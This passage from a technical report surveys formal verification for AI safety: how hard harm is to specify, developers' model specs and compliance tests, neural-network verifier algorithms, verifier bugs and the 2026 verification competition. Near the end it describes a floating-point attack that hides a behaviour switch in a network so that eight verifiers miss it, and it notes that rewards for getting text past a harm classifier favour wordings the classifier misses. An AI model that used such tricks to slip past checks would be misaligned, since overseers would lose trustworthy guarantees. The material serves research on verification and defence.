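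All three positions treat safety as a single property, but whether a requirement can be formally specified can depend on its wording. Dalrymple and colleagues' easy targets include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a given region, and a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list of known pathogen sequences is formal, and a computer can check an order against it, but a slightly altered pathogen gets past it. In a later example, they ask that the synthesiser reject any sequence that could be used to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, which depends on what molecules do inside the body. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, complained that one proposed guarantee about human biology would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

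### Being stricter than necessary

Designers who cannot define harm can look for a condition that is sufficient for safety without being necessary. For example, they could restrict the painkiller chatbot to answering questions about medicines with one of 200 texts that pharmacists have approved. No one can prove that S ⊆ I even then, because I has no formal definition. But the pharmacists can read all 200 texts and make sure that each one falls within I, without having to find the exact boundary of I.

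Some broader conditions are meant to cover every kind of harm at once. Dalrymple and colleagues mention proposals to require that an AI system has no incentive to influence the outside world, or no incentive to learn about it. These conditions can be stated without the word "harm", but they would rule out much useful behaviour. An assistant with no incentive to influence the outside world has no reason to book a table, for example. The approved texts also lose some usefulness, because each has to be safe for every reader, including those with liver disease. Many of them will therefore end with advice to ask a pharmacist.

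### Specifying the car instead of the pedestrian

Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole car rather than its recognition module, then deriving requirements for the parts from the requirement for the whole. Suppose the car must never hit a stationary object in its path. It travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before braking and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, or 26.25 metres in all. The recognition module therefore has to report every solid object in the car's path from at least 27 metres away. It doesn't have to distinguish a person from a fallen lamp post, so the specification no longer needs the term "pedestrian".

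Once objects can move, the specification again has to distinguish people from other objects, because a person at the kerb may step into the road, unlike a lamp post. If the car treats them alike, it has to crawl past every lamp post or drive dangerously fast past people. The method also relies on the unwanted event being physical and measurable. A collision is both, but a whole-system specification for a chatbot has to cover the effects of its answers on the people who read them, which again requires defining harm.

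### Formulas that call a classifier

A specification at level 4 can say that the car must stay two metres away from anything that a classifier *c* labels "pedestrian". The rule is written in logic but uses a trained network for the one concept that nobody can define. The proof's guarantee therefore depends on what "pedestrian" means. If it means whatever *c* labels as one, the proof can hold without exception, but it does not cover a person whom *c* mistakes for a shadow. A proof about actual people must also assume that *c* recognises them, and the evidence for this is statistical.

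Suppose *c* misses one person in 10,000 and each car passes 200 people a day. A fleet of 1,000 cars will pass 20 people a day to whom the guarantee does not apply, however rigorous the rest of the proof. This may still be much better than having no rule, and the proof has narrowed the question to one error rate that engineers can measure. But that rate holds only for situations like those in the test. A car is unlikely to seek out people whom the classifier misses. The problem is worse for a language model trained with rewards for getting text past a classifier of harmful content, because the training favours the wordings that the classifier gets wrong.

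### A formal definition of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues also point to attempts to define harm directly, such as *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. Their definition requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. It also requires a number (a *utility*) for how good each outcome is for the person concerned, and a *default* utility for what that person could normally expect. Roughly, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than the default, and if taking this action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one.

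The default separates harming people from failing to do them a favour. An assistant that doesn't send you a thousand pounds leaves you worse off than if it had, but no worse off than you could expect, so it has not harmed you. The definition of harm uses a formal theory of causation because comparing outcomes alone fails in some cases. For example, a poisoner harms the victim even if a second poisoner stood ready and the victim would have died anyway.

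Suppose an assistant does not remind a patient to take a medicine, and the patient falls ill. If the patient had arranged to rely on the reminders, the default is good health and the assistant has done harm. If nobody had asked for reminders, the default may be the illness itself, in which case the assistant has done no harm. The definition settles each case, but only after someone has chosen the default. It replaces the vague word "harm" with three inputs that people can discuss separately, which is progress for a device with a narrow purpose. A general assistant would need different inputs for every user and situation.

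### What developers publish instead

Companies that build general assistants describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models and from users, and a "chain of command" determines which take priority. A small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions on things such as contributing to catastrophic risks, applies whatever developers and users say. A larger set of defaults, on matters such as tone and objectivity, applies unless somebody asks for something else. For grey areas, the Spec contains lists of considerations to weigh and pairs of good and bad replies. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the bad reply insists that the user first justify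 the idea ethically.

In this report's terms, the hard rules are a list of prohibited behaviours, and most of the rest of the Spec is guidance for choosing among permitted ones. OpenAI wants the Spec to list every high-level policy that matters for evaluation. But it compares the Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case, and doubts that everything important about a model's behaviour will always reduce to explicit rules.

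The latest version, from 29 October 2026, relies more on judgement because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models have to act well in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI organised the new text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also drops much of the detailed guidance on style and adds a section on using context to work out what people want. Anthropic takes a similar approach. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a document that explains the company's intentions and the reasons for them, and concedes that the model's outputs might not always match the document.

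This is close to the opposite of formal specification. Where the text differs from what the developers mean, they ask the model to follow what they mean. A verifier can't do this, because it has only the text. The developers' approach makes sense for a system that understands language well, but it leaves nothing to prove, because whether a reply is faithful to someone's intent is a matter of judgement. Examples can make the boundaries clearer if they cover hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples had answers that were never in doubt.

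The texts also change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list another revision on 18 August, ten weeks before the October one. Any proof about a model's compliance would have to be redone after each revision that affected it. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is little independent guidance on how to write such documents and identifies eight open problems.

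### Measuring compliance with a text

Since nobody can prove compliance, developers test for it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's public test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 important clauses of the Spec. Each prompt has a short note on what would count as compliance. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The model complies if it writes just one.

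Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and the note, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested. All of these models came out before the October version of the Spec.

The grader is a level 2 specification in practice, because a black-box AI system interprets a text. Guo and Wolfe found that the notes made grading more accurate, although in theory the Spec alone should be enough. The text therefore does not settle every case, even for a capable reader. The model with the highest score also did the grading. People checked the notes against replies they had labelled themselves, which limits any resulting bias but may not remove it.

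Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute percentages too seriously, since the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts are also text-only and mostly simple, everyday requests, with no attempts to trick the model. Even if the 596 prompts had been drawn at random from real use and the model had failed none of them, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.5%, or 5,000 failures per million conversations. The prompts were not drawn at random, so even a perfect score would not support that statistical guarantee.

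Independent tests give similar figures for older models. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, also using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% against Anthropic's constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation and giving regulated advice. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* divides the available evidence into observations of how models behave and information about how developers work, and finds significant gaps in both.

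### Mistakes in formal specifications

Writing a specification in logic makes it unambiguous, but it can still be wrong. Suppose a program is meant to sort a list of numbers, and its specification requires only that no number in the output is larger than the next one. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

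Experts make such omissions too. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems for coordinating several computers, each with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The proofs assumed that all these parts were correct. The researchers found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered.

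AI systems now write formal specifications as well as programs, so researchers have developed ways to test those specifications. *VERINA* (2025) checks whether a specification accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones, a test that the faulty sorting rule would fail on an empty list. The best model tested in mid-2025 wrote fully adequate specifications for about half of the 189 tasks, but models have improved greatly since, so results from then are out of date. *CLEVER* (2025) is stricter and requires the model to prove its specification equivalent to one that human experts wrote and kept hidden. This method works only where somebody already has a correct specification.

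Where no such reference exists, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems propose several specifications and generate cases on which they differ. Given the faulty sorting rule and a correct one, a program could show a person the input "3, 1" with an empty output and ask whether that is acceptable. The person can answer without reading a formula. But the method misses mistakes that all the candidates share. If every proposed rule for the traffic lights mentioned only the lights, comparing the rules would not reveal that a car could still be in the crossing.

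## How properties of a neural network are proved

A verifier for neural networks compares a formal specification with the network's weights. Let *f* be the function that the network computes, X the set of inputs that the guarantee has to cover, and Y the set of permitted outputs. The verifier has to settle whether

*f*(*x*) ∈ Y for every *x* ∈ X.

This is the condition B ⊆ S, where each behaviour is an input paired with its output. X is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on every input number, and Y is usually a list of linear inequalities. For an image classifier, Y might require the score for "pedestrian" to exceed the score for "lamp post". The verifier then only needs to check that the lowest possible value of the first score minus the second is above zero.

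A *local property* covers the inputs near one given input. In image recognition, X typically contains every picture that differs from a certain photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and Y requires the right label. Proofs for a thousand photographs cover only pictures within ε of one of those photographs. A *global property*, such as the rule against turning left towards a nearby aircraft, covers every input the system can receive. Global properties give stronger guarantees, but they are usually harder to prove because the network behaves in more different ways over a large X.

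Some requirements compare a network's outputs on two inputs. For example, a network that estimates how many database records match a search should never give a lower estimate for a wider search. A verifier can check this by treating two copies of the network as one larger network that takes both inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of the field's standard file format lets users state such requirements directly.

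### Looking for a counterexample

Most tools try to refute a property before they try to prove it, because one bad input settles the matter. Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂),

and the property *y* ≤ 1.5. The usual search method, *projected gradient descent*, starts at some point in X and works out which small change would push the output fastest towards a violation. It takes a step that way, moves back to the nearest point of X if it has left the box, and repeats. At (0.5, 0.2) both ReLUs are on, so *y* = 2*x*₁ = 1 and the search increases *x*₁. At (1, 0.2) it reaches *y* = 2, which refutes the property. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once.

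The same search fails from (−0.5, 0.2) because both ReLUs are off there, so *y* is zero and small changes to the input don't affect it. Tools therefore restart the search from many points, but as with other tests, failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. Ladner and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers planted counterexamples that this method tends to miss. A result of "proved" on one of those problems is therefore an error.

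### One network, three methods

The properties *y* ≤ 3.5 and *y* ≤ 2.5 are both true of this network, so no search will refute them.

The way to prove something about *y* that takes the least computation is to track the range of each number. The totals *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and *y* ≤ 4. This bound is too high because the first total reaches 2 only when *x*₂ = 1, and the second only when *x*₂ = −1. Tracking the ranges separately loses that connection, just as the verifier that tracked each traffic light's colours separately could not rule out two greens.

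Linear bounds keep the connection by expressing everything in terms of the inputs. For *z* between −2 and 2,

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *z*/2 + 1,

because the right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the graph sags below it. Using this for both ReLUs gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The exact maximum comes from splitting the problem according to which ReLUs are on, since *y* is a plain linear formula in each case.

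| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Formula for *y* | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| on | off | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| off | on | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

Intervals prove neither property. The linear bound proves *y* ≤ 3.5, but of these three methods only splitting proves *y* ≤ 2.5.

### Bound propagation

Tools apply the first two methods to large networks one layer at a time, which is called *bound propagation*. The interval version uses the limits on one layer's values to compute limits on the next layer's. It takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It is sound but incomplete, and in a deep network the small losses of precision in each layer can build up until the final range is too wide to be useful.

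The linear version is the basis of CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, and its successors. If a ReLU's total *z* can range from *l* < 0 to *u* > 0, the line above it is

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

Any line α*z* with α between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower bound. CROWN works backwards from the output, layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with one of its two lines until only the inputs remain. It first needs *l* and *u* for every ReLU, and finding them takes a similar calculation for each one, so the method requires far more computation than intervals do.

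The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. To bound *x* − ReLU(*x*) from above for *x* between −2 and 2, a tool needs a line α*x* that lies below the ReLU. With α = 0 it gets an upper bound of 2, and with α = 1 it gets 0, which is exact. A version called α-CROWN searches for good values of α automatically. The bounds are sound for every α in the permitted range, so a poor choice can make a proof attempt fail but cannot produce a false proof.

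If a ReLU's total never changes sign in X, its output is a linear formula and needs no approximation. Only the remaining ReLUs, which researchers call *unstable*, loosen the bounds. Bound propagation therefore works best on small boxes, where few ReLUs are unstable. In the 2026 competition, a deliberately simple tool that used gradient search and these bounds, without any splitting, proved 544 properties, while the best verifier proved 1,982. Some of that gap may come from hardware, because the simple tool ran without a graphics processor (GPU).

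### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* combines splitting with bounds that are quick to compute. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. If not, it splits the problem in two, computes bounds for each half, discards any half where they prove the property, and splits what is left again. The proof is complete when nothing is left, and the verifier stops early if it finds a counterexample.

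To prove *y* ≤ 2.5, the verifier might first split on the ReLU with total *x*₁ + *x*₂. If this ReLU is off, *y* equals the other ReLU's output, which is at most 2, so this case needs no further splitting. If it is on, the linear bound still reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1), so the verifier has to split on the second ReLU too. This leaves three cases instead of the four in the table. With hundreds of unstable ReLUs, discarding large groups of cases early can make the difference between finishing in minutes and not finishing in any practical time.

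A verifier can also split the input box. Cutting it into four equal slices along *x*₂ lowers the linear bound to 2.4, which is enough to prove *y* ≤ 2.5. Slicing can never prove *y* ≤ 2, although it is true, because the piece containing the corner (1, 1) always gets a bound slightly above 2. Splitting on ReLUs avoids this problem, and is complete if the verifier solves each final linear case exactly. Slicing suits networks with few inputs. *α,β-CROWN*, which won the 2026 competition, uses both kinds of splitting and computes bounds for many pieces at once on a GPU. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the simplest slicing rule in *α,β-CROWN* cuts each box across its longest side.

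The worst case is still exponential, since each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases. Much recent research is about avoiding splits or choosing them better. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, shrinks the box using bounds that failed to prove the property. In the example, *y* ≤ *x*₁ + 2 doesn't prove *y* ≤ 2.5, but it shows that a violation would need *x*₁ > 0.5. On the smaller box, both totals lie between −0.5 and 2, and the new lines give *y* ≤ 1.6*x*₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which proves the property without any splits. On one benchmark of drone controller stability, this technique reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%.

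*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries several splits, two levels deep, before committing to one. One of its scoring rules ranks a split that settles five other ReLUs in each half above one that settles nine in one half and one in the other, because the harder half accounts for most of the running time. The method let verifiers solve up to 57% more problems.

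### Reluplex, Marabou and other solvers

An older approach uses a solver for equations and inequalities. Reluplex, published in 2017, and its successor Marabou introduce one variable for each ReLU's input and another for its output. They combine the linear equations between layers, the limits on the network's inputs and the negation of the property, then search for values that satisfy all the constraints. If no such values exist, the property is true.

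*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the solver works. The solver first ignores the ReLUs and uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, to satisfy the other conditions. For the property *y* ≤ 2.5, it might choose the input (1, 0), where both totals are 1, and set both ReLU outputs to 1.5. That makes *y* = 3, but ReLU(1) is 1, not 1.5. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, adds the linear conditions for one of these ReLUs being "on" in one branch and "off" in the other, and tries again.

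Other tools give the job to a general solver for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. They add a switch *a*, equal to 0 or 1, for each unstable ReLU. If *z* lies between −2 and 2, the output *h* has to satisfy

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ 2*a*, *h* ≤ *z* + 2(1 − *a*).

Setting *a* = 1 forces *h* = *z*, and setting *a* = 0 forces *h* = 0. If *a* can take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two conditions gives *h* ≤ *z*/2 + 1, the same line as before. The linear bound therefore comes from relaxing the exact problem so that the switches can take fractional values.

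These methods are sound and complete if the solver's arithmetic is exact. They are slow, because each case requires solving a linear problem instead of propagating bounds. Newer solvers save time by recording which combinations of ReLU states led to a contradiction. If a contradiction depended only on ReLU 4 being on and ReLU 7 being off, the solver skips all remaining cases with that combination, whatever the states of the other ReLUs. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) added this to Marabou and proved properties 2.5 to 6 times faster on average.

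### Writing a logic puzzle as a network

No known method avoids the exponential worst case, because a network can encode *Boolean satisfiability*, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution.

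Here is a formula with two variables and four clauses. Each clause has a ReLU that detects when it is false. The inputs *p* and *q* are 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Clause | ReLU that equals 1 when the clause is false |
|---|---|
| *p* or *q* | ReLU(1 − *p* − *q*) |
| *p* or not *q* | ReLU(*q* − *p*) |
| not *p* or *q* | ReLU(*p* − *q*) |
| not *p* or not *q* | ReLU(*p* + *q* − 1) |

The last unit is the one that detected two green lights. Let the network's first output be *y*₁ = 1 minus the sum of the four units, so that *y*₁ ≥ 1 only if every clause is true. No combination of true and false achieves this, but *p* = *q* = ½ does, because it makes all four units zero. The network therefore needs a second output to rule out such half-truths. It adds up

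ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − ½)

for each variable *x*. This expression rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to ½ at *x* = ½ and falls back to 0 at *x* = 1, so *y*₂ ≤ 0 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1.

The formula has a solution if and only if some input in the box gives *y*₁ ≥ 1 and *y*₂ ≤ 0. For a formula with *v* variables and *c* clauses, the network needs one hidden layer of *c* + 2*v* units. A fast, exact verifier could therefore be used to solve logical formulas quickly. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100 such networks for testing verifiers on problems with known answers. Half of the networks come from formulas with a solution and half from formulas without one.

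Proving NP-completeness also requires showing that a program can check a solution quickly. A counterexample's coordinates might have too many digits for this, so *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) instead uses a guess of which ReLUs are on, which leaves a linear problem that a program can solve quickly. A follow-up, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), reports flaws in the earlier proofs but agrees with their conclusion. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is finding a counterexample, while proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete.

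Restricting the network's shape doesn't help much. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks with layers only four units wide.

### Worst cases and trained networks

Unless P = NP, every exact verifier will take impractically long on some networks. It may still be fast on a particular trained network, since training produces nothing like an encoded logic puzzle. A small X also removes much of the difficulty. If *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and *x*₂ between −0.2 and 0.2, both ReLUs in the worked example are always on, so the problem is linear. The theorem doesn't affect incomplete verifiers, which can always finish quickly if they are allowed to return "unknown".

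Trained networks can still be hard to verify in practice. The competition report describes a test in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to answer each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to verify. The verifier settled 95% of the questions and ran out of time on 2,994.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how its function is expressed. ReluSplitter, for example, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, by making stable ReLUs unstable. A ReLU whose input *z* always lies between 1 and 3 outputs *z*. The expression ReLU(*z* − 2) − ReLU(2 − *z*) + 2 has the same value, but it contains two unstable ReLUs. Developers can also do the reverse and look for networks that are easier to verify.

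### Training for verifiability

*Certified training* uses bound propagation to calculate an upper bound on the network's error over a box of inputs around each training example. Training reduces this bound along with the ordinary error, so the network learns to be robust and to have tight bounds.

In the worked example, intervals gave *y* ≤ 4 although the true maximum is 2. A training procedure that penalised the computed bound would favour something like *y* = 2 ReLU(*x*₁), for which intervals give exactly 2. The two functions agree wherever *x*₁ is at least as far from zero as *x*₂ and differ everywhere else. At (0, 1), for example, the original outputs 1 and the replacement outputs 0. If the original was right there, training for a tighter bound has made the network's output wrong at that point.

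The loss of accuracy is large for images. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained with recent methods on CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs in ten categories. One network labelled 83.5% of the test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would still be labelled correctly if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks trained only for accuracy label well over 95% of the photographs correctly, but an attacker can usually fool them with changes of this size.

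At the 2-step setting, a wider network labelled more photographs correctly (85.4%), but the verifier proved robustness for only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on another 14.3%, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. The wider network may therefore be the more robust of the two, but finding out will require faster verifiers.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) makes the trade-off adjustable by adding the width of the computed output range, multiplied by a factor β, to the error that training minimises. Raising β tightens the bounds but lowers accuracy. On both of the paper's benchmarks, the bounds were already tight at β = 0.05. Above that value, training could narrow the range only by flattening the function, which in the extreme case would make it constant and therefore trivial to verify but useless.

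### Mistakes by verifiers

A verifier is a large program, and bugs in it can make its "proved" results unreliable. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of these failures came from Agate, an unfinished tool with a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, but 94 came from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one came from the winner. The organisers count both kinds of failure together, so the figures don't show how many false properties a tool declared proved.

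Rounding causes subtler errors, because proofs usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, while computers keep only a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both. Each unit of a network adds up many products, and the order in which it adds them depends on the processor, the software and even the number of inputs processed at once.

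In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) turned this into an attack by hiding sums like these in a network that reads handwritten digits and using the results to switch its behaviour. One version was right 98.11% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% of the time in 32-bit arithmetic. Another went from 0.11% to 98.11% when a GPU processed ten images at a time instead of one. All eight verifiers they tested missed the switch between 32 and 64 bits. Several of these verifiers handle their own rounding errors correctly, but they prove facts about a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the network that runs rounds its results.

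Even if no developer plants such a switch, ordinary rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). The paper discusses verifying the program code that runs the network instead of the idealised function. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation would be sound for the deployed network if it used the same precision, rounding and order of operations as that network. This requires hardware that always adds in the same order, which many systems lack. Modelling the machine exactly can also make verification harder. For networks that use low-precision whole numbers, with specifications about individual bits, verification is "PSPACE-hard" according to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023). Researchers believe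 PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

Rounding has made it unclear which verifier is right when their results conflict. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a tiny amount, so in principle one tool could correctly prove a property while another refuted it under the competition's rules. Since 2026, a counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if, when the organisers run the network, it satisfies the stated conditions exactly.

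### Proofs that a second program can check

A counterexample can be checked without trusting the tool that found it. When a property is true, some verifiers supply a certificate that a much simpler program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier either.

For *y* ≤ 2.5, the certificate lists the three cases from branch and bound and gives a short calculation for each. If both ReLUs are on, *y* = 2*x*₁, and doubling the condition *x*₁ ≤ 1 gives *y* ≤ 2. If only the first is on, *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, and adding *x*₁ ≤ 1 and *x*₂ ≤ 1 gives *y* ≤ 2. If the first is off, *y* is the second ReLU's output, so the linear bound gives *y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. The checker confirms, without any search, that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. *Farkas' lemma*, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of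 linear conditions is contradictory.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such certificates to Marabou in 2022. Producing them increased the running time by 5.7% on average for a collision-avoidance system. But the certificates can be very long. If every true property had a short one, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens proofs by 37% to 82% by removing steps that the final argument doesn't use. Producing proofs also rules out some of the shortcuts that make verifiers fast. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to recover one of them by proving separately that a simplified network is a safe substitute for the original.

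Designers of certificates have to decide how much work to leave to the checker. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer record only the list of cases and let the checker solve the linear problem in each one. Their checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with 20,000 for a leading verifier. Proving and checking together succeeded within 1,000 seconds on 363 of 400 problems, compared with 70 for Marabou and its own checker. But the checker relies on Gurobi, a large commercial solver, so users have to trust Gurobi too.

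Picid writes out every step of a proof in a standard format, and an independent program checks the steps with exact arithmetic. In tests without parallel processing, 510 of the 514 proofs that the checker finished checking were valid, three had gaps and one was wrong. Picid reported one property as proved that Marabou refuted with a counterexample, but the proof had gaps that showed which cases could contain the error. This approach is slow. On the collision-avoidance networks, finding a proof took more than four minutes on average, and checking it took almost three more.

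Some researchers try to prove the verifier itself correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this generally intractable for such large and heavily optimised programs, but it is possible for parts of them. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the component that divides up the inputs in one verifier works correctly and always finishes. *TorchLean* (2026) contains a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that its interval bounds are sound. Work on the full α,β-CROWN method is still under way.

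The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs from every tool. The developers of Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it had no recorded wrong answers. One reason to require proofs is that users with a trustworthy checker could rely on the proofs from such a tool without having to trust the code that the AI wrote.

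## What has been proved about working networks

Since 2017, developers of verifiers have tested their tools on the same 45 small networks, which give advice on avoiding mid-air collisions. Researchers built the networks as a prototype for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. The table was in effect an item-by-item list, with a score for each of five advisories in every situation on a fine grid. The networks approximate the table and use far less memory.

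Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights and constants. The inputs are the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction θ, its heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values).

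### Two rules for avoiding a collision

Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, published ten properties of these networks in 2017. Property 3 forbids the advisory "no turn" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Property 5 requires a sharp right turn when a close intruder is approaching from the left.

| | Property 3 | Property 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400 |
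| Direction of intruder (radians, left is positive) | −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 | 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4 |
| Relative heading (radians) | ψ ≥ 3.10 | −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | *v* ≥ 980 | 100 ≤ *v* ≤ 400 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | *w* ≥ 960 | 0 ≤ *w* ≤ 400 |
| Required scores | *y*(no turn) > the lowest of the other four | *y*(sharp right) < each of the other four |

Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 questions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the July 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per question. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) answered all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, proved the first property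 on each of the 45 networks in under three seconds.

A network can violate a property without being faulty. Katz and colleagues exempted three networks from property 3. These networks handle encounters in which the aircraft won't reach the same altitude for at least a minute, so doing nothing may be sensible. The competition applies the property to all 45 networks, and those three violate it, but any mistake here is in the specification.

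The 186 answers leave most of the networks' behaviour unspecified. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the possible inputs. Some of the other properties cover far more, but property 5 applies to just one of the 45 networks. Property 3 also permits four of the five advisories, so a network can satisfy it even if it advises a turn in the wrong direction. A complete specification would require the networks to agree with the old table in every situation, which is unlikely because they only approximate it.

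The 2026 competition also included 50 new questions about whether these networks are monotonic, meaning roughly that an output moves in only one direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. All these properties concern single outputs, so a network that satisfied all of them might still give a series of advisories that leads to a collision.

### The 2026 competition

The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions.

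| Tool | Score (out of 2,400) | Proved | Refuted | Wrong answers or invalid counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

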